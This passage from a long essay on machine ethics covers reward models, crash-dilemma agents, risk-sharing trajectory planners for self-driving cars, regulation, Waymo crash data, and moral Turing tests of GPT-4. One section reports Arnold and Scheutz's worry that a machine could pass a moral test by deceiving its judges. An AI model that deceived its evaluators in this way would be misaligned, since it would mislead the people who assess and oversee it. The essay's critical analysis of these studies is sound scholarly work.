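2. A neural network, the reward model, gives each option a score, r. At first the scores are more or less random.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. The scores then serve as the reward for training a policy.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

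P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A's score is 1.2 and B's is 0.2. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the algorithm moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the algorithm moves them closer together, and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong because that choice was less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained their well-being scores with this formula, and the values of life in Sütfeld and colleagues' study work in much the same way. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The best-fitting difference is about 0.4 if 60 out of 100 people prefer A, and about 2.2 if 90 do.

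The reward model's estimate of how much better A is thus depends on how many people choose it. If everybody thinks A is very slightly better, they all choose A, and the algorithm can keep improving the fit by moving the scores apart without limit, which makes a tiny preference look enormous. A policy that maximises the score also ignores minority preferences, since it will choose A every time even if 40% of people preferred B.

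### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to compare people's preferences with two ethical theories. Their program would take over from a self-driving car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and would choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

They wrote 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. The program receives each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it has and how many pedestrians are in each direction. The "correct" answers came from a rule book, in which the utilitarian answer was the action that hits the fewest pedestrians and the Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, provided the preferences by choosing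 the more ethically appropriate outcome from each pair they were shown.

The reward has three parts:

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

R_base covers basic safety constraints, and R_learned is the reward model's score. R_explicit is a penalty taken from one of the theories, and λ switches it on (1) or off (0). The utilitarian penalty is proportional to the number of pedestrians hit. The Kantian penalty is −100 if the car swerves and hits somebody, and 0 otherwise. By default λ was 0, so neither penalty applied and the two raters' preferences had the most influence.

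A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the penalties. A car with two passengers is heading for three pedestrians. Swerving left would hit one pedestrian, and swerving right would hit a wall and kill both passengers.

| Action | Pedestrians hit | Passengers killed | Utilitarian penalty | Kantian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Swerve left | 1 | 0 | −1 | −100 |
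| Swerve right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian penalty favours the wall because it ignores passengers. A real utilitarian would count everyone and, if every pedestrian hit would die, swerve left. The Kantian penalty treats the wall and staying on course as equally good, although the rule book allows only staying on course. Kant's principle also probably does not forbid swerving left. Mbrice and colleagues describe the penalty as a ban on using a pedestrian as a means, but the car does not use the person on the left for anything. The swerve would save the other three just as well if the road on the left were empty.

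With the penalties off, the total reward depends only on R_base and R_learned. Suppose the reward model, trained on the raters' choices, scores the three actions at −1, −0.5 and 1.5, and that R_base is −1 for the first two and −2 for hitting the wall. The totals are −1, −0.65 and 0.45, so the car hits the wall. The car would swerve left instead only if R_base for hitting the wall were below about −5.7.

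### What the agent learned

The agent trained with human feedback matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Mbrice and colleagues report that it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of all scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and trained the agent on the reward built into the simulated scenarios, its agreement with the utilitarian answers peaked at 90.3%.

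In the Kantian version, the agent learned to stay on course every time. A program that ignored the scenario would do the same, so the result provides no evidence about Kantian reasoning. Mbrice and colleagues treat it only as a check that their software worked.

The correct utilitarian answer was to swerve left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. A car that always swerved left would therefore match about half the answers, more than the trained agent did. But the agent was tested on only 40 scenarios, so chance alone could explain the gap. Its score of 17 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 58%.

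The 90.3% is not quite comparable with the 42.5% because it is the highest point on a training curve. It also can't be the result of one run through the 40 test scenarios, where 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%. The difference is still too large to dismiss, but it is hardly surprising that an agent learns the utilitarian answers better without a reward that often conflicts with them.

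The agent trained with human feedback never swerved left, only staying on course or swerving right, which is the most puzzling result. If the test scenarios had the same mix of answers as the full set, about 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the agent got all of these wrong. It must then have been right in 17 of the other 20 or so. This looks more like a failure with one action than a general departure from utilitarianism.

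The preferences came from only two people, which makes it impossible to tell a common human attitude from a personal quirk. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a reward model needs many more raters to be stable. They also kept no statistics on how well the people who applied the rule book agreed with one another.

### A corrupted objective or a better morality

On one reading, the human feedback corrupted the objective. A designer who wants a car to minimise casualties can count them without asking anyone. Psychologists have found that people judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Mbrice and colleagues think their raters shared this bias and were also impressed by heroism. If a car hits three people instead of one because two students disliked swerving, their feedback has caused two more deaths. The training record gives this reading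 some support. The reward model's score levelled off during training while the agent's results by the utilitarian standard continued to decline, which Mbrice and colleagues attribute to the reward model fitting noise in the preferences.

On the other reading, the raters saw something that the utilitarian answers leave out. Many people believe it is worse to steer a car into someone who was safe than to fail to steer it away from someone already in danger. Many also think that people may accept a risk for themselves that they may not impose on others, and passengers have at least chosen to get into the car. Calling these judgements errors assumes that utilitarianism is correct. Mbrice and colleagues are drawn to this reading as well, and conclude that the agent learned ethics as people practise it.

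The 42.5% figure cannot settle the question, because it counts every departure from the utilitarian answer as a mistake, even if it was an improvement. It also measures agreement with the rule book. Showing that the agent had faithfully learned the raters' morality would require comparing its choices with theirs in new scenarios.

"Self-sacrifice" is also a misleading word for what the agent did, because a driverless car that crashes into a wall to spare a pedestrian sacrifices its passengers, who may have had no say in it. Bonnefon and colleagues' survey found that people prefer their own car to protect its passengers, so the two raters might have chosen differently if they had imagined themselves or their children in the back seat.

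Self-sacrifice doesn't easily explain the low score either. If the utilitarian answer excludes passengers from the count, as the rule book's definition suggests, then sacrificing them to spare pedestrians is often the utilitarian choice. Self-sacrifice is a better explanation if the answers are based on total casualties, which is how Mbrice and colleagues describe the utilitarian aim elsewhere.

Neither reading explains why the agent would swerve right but never left. A dislike of swerving should apply to both directions, and so should admiration for heroism, unless the scenarios usually put the heroic option on the right. To find the cause, researchers could swap left and right in every scenario and retrain the agent on the mirrored choices. If it then swerved left and never right, it would be following something in the scenarios or in the raters' judgements. If it still never swerved left,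 the cause would be a fault in the training, and we would learn very little about human morality from the result.

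## How self-driving cars share risk

The Ethical Decision Head takes over only in unavoidable crashes, which most cars will never face. Ordinary driving involves smaller and much more common moral choices. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) gives the example of how much distance a car keeps from other people, and argues that such choices determine what counts as a fair distribution of risk in traffic.

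Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring them, and that at 1.2 metres the chance is two in a million. No cyclist could detect the difference. But a fleet that passes a million cyclists a day would injure about 365 more of them a year at the shorter distance, and whoever set the distance would have chosen that risk for all of them.

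Better engineering can reduce these risks but not remove them. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* points out that at 100 kilometres an hour, a loaded lorry takes eight seconds to stop and a car takes three, and that nobody can predict what everyone nearby will do in that time.

### Why rare dilemmas mislead designers

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, call it a fallacy to base the ethics of cars on extreme cases. In the United States in 2013 there were 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, and few of those crashes can have involved a choice of victim. Trolley problems also allow only two terrible options, which excludes most of what a driver can do, including anything that might help. Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, and Etzioni and Etzioni think the same is true of ethics. For example, people use the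 ticking time bomb scenario to argue that torture is justified, though almost no real decision about torture resembles it.

Dilemmas are also hard to learn from because they are rare. One emergency may involve a kitten and the next a school bus, so a car that learned by watching a human driver would need several lifetimes of observation to see enough examples.

False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose a car faces a real choice of victims once in 100 million miles, and its software wrongly detects one once in 10 million miles. Over 100 million miles, a program for crash dilemmas would take control eleven times, ten of them by mistake, and each time it could steer the car at somebody.

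Etzioni and Etzioni would leave most decisions to the law, which society has already agreed on. For choices the law leaves open, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers an owner's moral preferences from their behaviour and passes them on to the car. Their simple example is a thermostat that monitors a household for a week and learns how warm its members like to be. In the very rare cases neither covers, the car should choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance should compensate the victim.

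Dilemmas are rare, but the proposed remedies, choosing at random and following the law, are less convincing. Choosing at random seems wrong if one option would kill ten people and the other would bruise one. The law also leaves gaps in ordinary driving. In an example that *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* borrows from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a car that never crosses double yellow lines waits behind a fallen branch on an empty road until someone clears it.

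The ethics bot is the most doubtful part of the plan. Etzioni and Etzioni would let it decide whether a car passes pedestrians as closely as the law allows or gives them plenty of room. They argue that society leaves such choices to individuals because it has judged that the choices do no significant harm. That may be true of one driver, but a choice that is nearly harmless on each trip can still injure hundreds of people when a fleet repeats it.

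### Estimating each person's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that uses the same method for everyday manoeuvres and emergencies. At every time step it works as follows:

1. It generates many paths that the car could take over the next few seconds.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user nearby, including the people in the car.
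3. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps only those at the highest level available. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option.
4. It gives each remaining path a cost, follows the cheapest one, and starts again at the next time step.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability p comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm, H, runs from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). It depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

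Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by about 8.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A second formula converts Δv into harm, using coefficients fitted to American crash records. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for people without protection, such as cyclists, so the same collision produces very different values of H for the two sides.

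The harm estimate already contains several moral decisions. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out property damage and people's age and gender. They also avoid the disagreeable question of whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life, by basing H on the probability of any serious injury. As a result, two crashes that are both almost certain to injure someone seriously get nearly the same score, even if only one is likely to be fatal.

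The chance of hitting a particular cyclist varies along a path. The planner uses the highest risk at any moment, because the risks at successive moments are not independent and adding them would count the same danger repeatedly.

The maximum acceptable risk works like a constraint with an exception for emergencies. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, so the car stays behind them. Geisslinger and colleagues compare it to a speed limit, which also trades some safety for mobility, though the amount is left implicit. They don't propose a figure for the maximum acceptable risk and think society should debate it.

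### Two ways past a cyclist

When valid paths are available, the cost of each combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When none is available, only risk counts. The risk part is a weighted sum of several scores, of which the main three are:

- Total risk, divided by the number of people: (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n. This is the utilitarian part.
- Inequality, which is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every pair.
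- Worst harm, which is the largest H that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.

Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist (path A) or swing out towards an oncoming van (path B). The risks in this example are invented and much larger than in real traffic.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Van driver | Total risk | Sum of pairwise differences |
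|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass closely | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| B: swing out | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Path A has the lower total risk, but the cyclist bears most of it. Path B has a slightly higher total and shares it far more evenly. There are three people and three pairs, so both scores are divided by three and the division makes no difference to the comparison. If only these two scores count, and total risk has weight w, path A wins when

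0.01w > 0.06(1 − w)

which means that w must be more than 6/7, or about 86%. A pure utilitarian, with w = 1, sends the car close to the cyclist. A designer who gives the two scores equal weight sends it towards the van.

A well-known drawback of equality as a goal is that making the better-off worse off also reduces inequality. For example, a path C that gives all three people a risk of 0.05 is no safer for the cyclist than path A and five times as dangerous for the other two. But with equal weights, the planner scores A and C exactly the same, and if equality gets any more weight, the planner chooses C over A. Designers could prevent this by discarding, before scoring, any path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody.

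Even when all three scores have equal weights, the worst-harm score can easily overwhelm the other two, because it is not multiplied by a probability. Suppose the worst outcome on path A is a collision that does the cyclist harm of 0.5, and the worst on path B is a head-on crash that does the passenger harm of 0.8. If each weight is 1 and γ is also 1, the total is 0.55 for path A and 0.83 for path B, so the car passes the cyclist closely after all. Raising γ shrinks the worst-harm score, since H is less than 1, but the car does not choose path B until γ exceeds about 18.

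Geisslinger and colleagues trace this score to Rawls, as Leben does with the maximin rule. But Leben's version compares people's chances of survival, so a very unlikely crash would not determine the choice. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports a published objection by Kirchmair and Paulo that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can oppose each other. The example confirms that they conflict. The planner's job is to weigh conflicting considerations, so this isn't a fault in itself, but much of the planner's ethics then depends on the weights. They play a similar role to degrees of belief under moral uncertainty, and are just as hard to justify.

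### People who bring the risk on themselves

Another score gives less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues give each road user a responsibility value r between 0 and 1, and subtract r × R from the total-risk score. A pedestrian who steps out in front of cars, counting on them to brake, would get a higher value than one who crosses at a green light. Every motorised road user gets a small value regardless of behaviour, because heavy, fast vehicles make roads deadly.

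The value r never reaches 1, so that the car always gives some weight to the risk to the person at fault. However, the published formula divides the total risk by the number of people but does not divide the responsibility term. Taken literally, it would lower a path's cost when three people are present and the risk increases for anyone whose r is above one third. This must be a slip, since Geisslinger and colleagues say the car should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but it shows how a small error in a formula can reverse its moral meaning.

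Judging responsibility is also difficult in practice. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker. And if the car's makers assign the values, they have an interest in finding other people responsible.

### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk.

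Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to about the same risk, but the ethical planner exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less. In the simulated accidents, the total harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners, although there were too few accidents to conclude much.

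This planner calculates its choice afresh at every step and does not learn a policy. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put the same three scores into reinforcement learning. Their agent earns reward for making progress at a suitable speed, plus 25 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The ethical scores form a separate cost, and the agent must keep the expected total cost, D, below a limit η. Training maximises

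J − λ(D − η)

where J is the expected reward. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under it. The result is a penalty whose size adjusts until the constraint holds, so the designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. But the limit applies to an average over many drives, so it would permit an occasional very dangerous manoeuvre if the rest were safe enough.

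Dangerous moments are rare in recordings of real traffic, so an agent that learns from every moment equally gets too few examples of them. Li and Okhrin therefore made the agent replay the moments where its predictions had been least accurate, including those where it had misjudged the risk. They trained it on 1,300 recorded scenarios from American cities and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risks for three kinds of training. In the selfish version, training counted only the risk to the car.

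| Training | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Adding either cost made the car much safer for everyone. In one test, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road while traffic fills the opposite lane. The agent trained on reward alone tried to overtake through a very small gap, while the ethical agent stayed behind the cyclist.

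Li and Okhrin suggest that considering others also protects the car itself, since the ethical version had the lower risk to the car at two of the three limits. At the loosest limit, the selfish car was safer for its passengers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ethical cost adds up three scores where the selfish cost has only one, so the same limit is probably stricter for the ethical car. The results also varied a lot between scenarios. For the ethical car at the strictest limit, the standard deviation of the risk to others was 0.074, slightly more than the average.

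The gap between ethical and selfish training was much smaller than the gap between either one and training on reward alone. A car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the other party, so much of the benefit comes from accounting for risk at all. The ethical scores matter most where interests diverge, as they do between a car and a cyclist.

### Taking other people's point of view

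Even a safe manoeuvre can frighten other people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for this by estimating collision risk from both the car's perspective and that of each other road user, who is uncertain about the car's movements. An egoistic version of the planner minimises the first estimate, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two.

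The tests used 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 took place at a T-junction, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Few good models exist yet of what people expect a self-driving car to do, so the researchers set other road users' uncertainty by hand at three levels. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put its own passengers in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version.

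In a merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well and slowed down to join behind them when they couldn't, so it was not simply more cautious. A considerate driver behaves in roughly the same way, and a rule such as "always leave a large gap" would not reproduce this behavior.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* likens the extra risk that the car accepts to human behaviour. The evidence comes from Krügel and Uhl's experiments, in which people positioned a car on a screen. The 2026 simulations included no human drivers and, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' tests, the other vehicles did not react to the car. On a real road, other drivers might brake to let it in or take advantage of its courteous driving.

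The 2026 study criticises Geisslinger and colleagues for treating risk as the same for both parties to a collision. The criticism is only partly fair, because their harm formula gives very different values for a cyclist and a car. However, their planner does not estimate what the cyclist expects the car to do.

### Balancing theory with public expectations

None of these planners includes a basis for choosing its weights. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AV Ethics Project, describes two conflicting demands on a car's policy. The policy has to meet people's moral expectations well enough for them to trust it, because people will not buy or tolerate cars that offend those expectations, and without wide adoption the cars cannot prevent many accidents. But it should also leave out the prejudice and selfishness that those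 expectations include.

Their proposal, the Ethical Valence Theory, keeps the two demands apart:

- Each road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely the car would injure that person. This is the contribution of moral theory.
- Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how important the public thinks it is to protect someone of that kind.
- A moral profile is the rule that decides between the passengers and everyone else on the basis of claims and valences.

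The 2020 version of the theory applies only when every possible action would lead to a collision or break a traffic rule. Evans and colleagues consider a car carrying three people that can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. In their illustrative ranking, the pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers the lowest. They compare two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

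| Profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

The altruistic and egoistic profiles swap choices when the speed changes. At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian. The egoistic car hits the wall because it is not allowed to put the pedestrian at severe risk. At 27 km/h, neither collision counts as severe, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car runs over the pedestrian.

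Either choice is defensible at the higher speed, because the estimated harm to the passengers from hitting the wall (15.8) is almost the same as the harm to the pedestrian (15.7). But a buyer who chose an "altruistic" car would probably be horrified to learn that it spares children only at low speed. If the aim is to match public expectations, researchers should ask people about both the principle behind a profile and the outcomes it produces.

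Valences raise a more basic difficulty because they could include the kinds of feature that the Moral Machine asked about, and the illustrative ranking uses age. Evans and colleagues recognise that official guidelines forbid this, and they suggest ranking people by their vulnerability as road users instead. That would be easier to defend, but vulnerability already affects the strength of a person's claim, so the valence might do little more than count it a second time.

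### Driving "without ethics"

Four of the same five researchers developed the theory further in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. The "without ethics" in the title describes the car, which they argue makes no ethical decisions of its own, because a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them and a value such as dignity cannot be computed. They give the example of an imaginary coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve. If it always serves young men and never old women, it discriminates, even though it has no concept of age or gender. Its designers therefore have to limit what it may do, and in the researchers' view machine ethics consists only of setting such limits.

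The chapter separates structural ethics, which concerns matters such as transparency and privacy, from tactical ethics, which concerns how a machine should treat people whose claims conflict. It first suggests that structural ethics is enough for regular driving, because a car can then satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. This overlooks the small risks that a car imposes whenever it passes someone. Later, though, the chapter says that limits on risk are necessary in all situations, and adds valences to the reward for ordinary driving:

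consequences = traffic-law score + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is a negative score for moving into the path of road user i, and wᵢ reflects how that person's claim compares with the passengers'. A higher wᵢ makes the car slow down or leave more room. The chapter also discusses rules for unavoidable crashes, such as one that forbids the car from mounting the pavement because the people there had no part in creating the danger.

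So the car still has an ethics, and its designers are responsible for it. This helpfully corrects talk of cars that "decide" who deserves to live, but it makes little difference to the engineering, because somebody has to choose w₁ whether or not we call the result a moral decision.

### What the law requires

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. For unavoidable accidents, the rules forbid "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", as quoted by Evans and colleagues. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

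These two statements are hard to reconcile. A planner that moves away from a cyclist and towards a van reduces one person's risk by increasing another's, which looks like offsetting. Perhaps a general policy is different because nobody knows in advance whom it will injure, so everyone can expect to benefit from it. This justification is much weaker once a crash is certain and the victims can be identified.

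The commission's rules were only advice, but a German law in force since July 2021 made part of them binding. It requires cars that drive themselves in approved areas to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner meets the second requirement, but one that ranked road users by age would not. The law does not specify how much weight to give total risk relative to equality.

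International guidance is vaguer. A United Nations framework says that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", but it leaves open which risks are tolerable.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already use a similar phrase to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation system depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the detailed requirements for meeting the safety standard are still being developed in 2026.

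The British benchmark is close to human-quality morality, but it sets only a level of safety. Two cars can be equally safe overall and still endanger different people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* warns that the public might reject cars that reduced total deaths but killed more cyclists.

### Crash rates so far

The best evidence on this question comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. For about 96 million miles up to June 2025, Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any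 injury.

Cyclists and pedestrians have therefore shared in the improvement, which is reassuring because a car could easily protect its passengers at their expense. The figures are much less informative about deaths. Waymo's total in June 2025 was about 154 million kilometres (96 million miles). At the American rate that Etzioni and Etzioni cite, human drivers would cause only about one death over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* calculates that a car would need to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver in this respect.

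The human figures are also averages, so they include people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Careful and competent drivers crash less often. If they had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, a car with 80% fewer than average would still have 60% fewer than they do. A car with only 40% fewer than average would have more than they do, so it would fail the British standard.

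A crash rate includes only the risks that end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No child was hurt, so these incidents did not worsen the company's injury figures.

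## Testing whether a machine's morality is good enough

Crash rates miss some dangerous behaviour, so examiners need other ways to test how a machine treats people. One is to have judges compare its moral decisions with a person's. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed two versions of this comparison in 2000.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if people who question it can't tell its answers from a human's. In the moral version, judges look at moral judgements or actions from a person and a machine, and try to identify the machine. One problem is that a machine could fail by being too good. If human drivers sometimes lose their temper with cyclists and the machine never does, judges will be able to identify it by its patience.

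Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a comparative test in which judges say whether a machine or a person acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than they choose the person.

This version gives the machine credit for behaving better than a human, but it measures only how often each agent did worse, not how badly. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of drives. They find the person worse in 80, always for some small impatience, and the machine worse in 20, including one where it ran over a cyclist. The machine passes easily. The result also depends on which person the machine is compared with, since a car that drives slightly better than a drunk driver would pass if compared with one.

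Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to judging a machine's morality by how well it imitates humans, even if the judges look at its actions as well as its conversation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judges, or reach acceptable answers by bad reasoning. It might also pass while behaving worse than it could, for example by copying the limits of human attention.

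Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification. Designers would build the machine to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that examiners could inspect them. This would suit Dargasz's agent, whose rules anyone can read, but it is much harder to apply to a trained policy made up of millions of numbers. Verification can show that a machine follows its norms, but somebody still has to judge whether those norms are good.

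### How people rate machines' moral judgements

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten actions were or were not wrong. The actions ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each action with GPT-4's first answer, and showed the pairs to 286 American adults without saying that a machine had written one answer in each pair.

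The participants preferred GPT-4's answers, so it passed the comparative test. On average, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. The margin was about three pairs for intelligence and one for virtue, and there was no difference for compassion. But GPT-4 failed the original test, because when the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, the participants identified it about 71% of the time.

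Participants may have recognized GPT-4 because its answers were better, as Aharoni and colleagues suggest, but about 70% mentioned its choice of words and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style. That is plausible because nearly everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so judges have little to compare except the explanations. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, people also detected the machine more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time.

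Other researchers have used harder questions and a more impressive opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The study had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

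Lay people may miss flaws that an expert would notice, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited experts. They used 20 dilemmas published in Appiah's column after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have seen his replies, and gave GPT-4 one of his other replies as a guide to style. Judges who saw both replies without labels preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and the experts, a panel of scholars and clergy, 55.5%. But only 11 experts made this comparison, and their choices are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

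In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that labelling the source affected which advice people preferred. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather consult a human expert than an AI. Among those who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Anyone running a comparative test should therefore hide from the judges which answer is the machine's.

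All these ratings measure how good an answer looks to the judges. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction even more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models also had a systematic bias between answering "yes" and "no". A reader can't notice such a bias from a single well-written answer. One of the researchers, Maier, warns that advice can seem compelling without being sound.

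### What dilemmas can and cannot test

Most benchmarks score a machine against a stored set of answers, which is cheaper than using judges. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that moral dilemmas are unsuitable for such benchmarks because they are designed to have no right answer.

The argument depends on what philosophers use dilemmas for. Foot introduced the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion, partly because few people have strong prior opinions about trolleys. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it, although the number of deaths is the same. To explain the difference, Foot suggested that our duties not to harm people usually outweigh our duties to help them. LaCroix points out that Foot's distinction may explain these intuitions if you have them, but the example doesn't establish that diverting the trolley is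 right.

Matching the Moral Machine's survey data shows that a program agrees with the people who answered the survey. LaCroix fears that researchers will treat this agreement as ethics itself, and that a manufacturer could then call its car ethical because it scores well on trolley problems. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this, but says that researchers often present their results as more than a measure of public opinion.

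The claim that dilemmas have no right answer seems too strong, since a question can be very hard and still have one. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate a machine if somebody had already established the correct moral theory. The argument also doesn't apply to easy cases. Hendrycks and colleagues removed examples that people disagreed about, and a model that classifies poisoning a neighbour as acceptable is wrong on any plausible theory.

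LaCroix thinks dilemmas are good for finding out which features of a situation affect people's intuitions. Philosophers change one detail at a time until the intuition changes, and then ask why. Designers can do the same with a machine. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes a test that put two trolley cases to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of its answers and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini, a small reasoning model, recommended diverting in 99.2% and pushing in 40.1%. We can tell from this, without knowing the right answer, that both models treat pushing differently from diverting and that o1-mini is much more likely to recommend either.

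### How far models are from people

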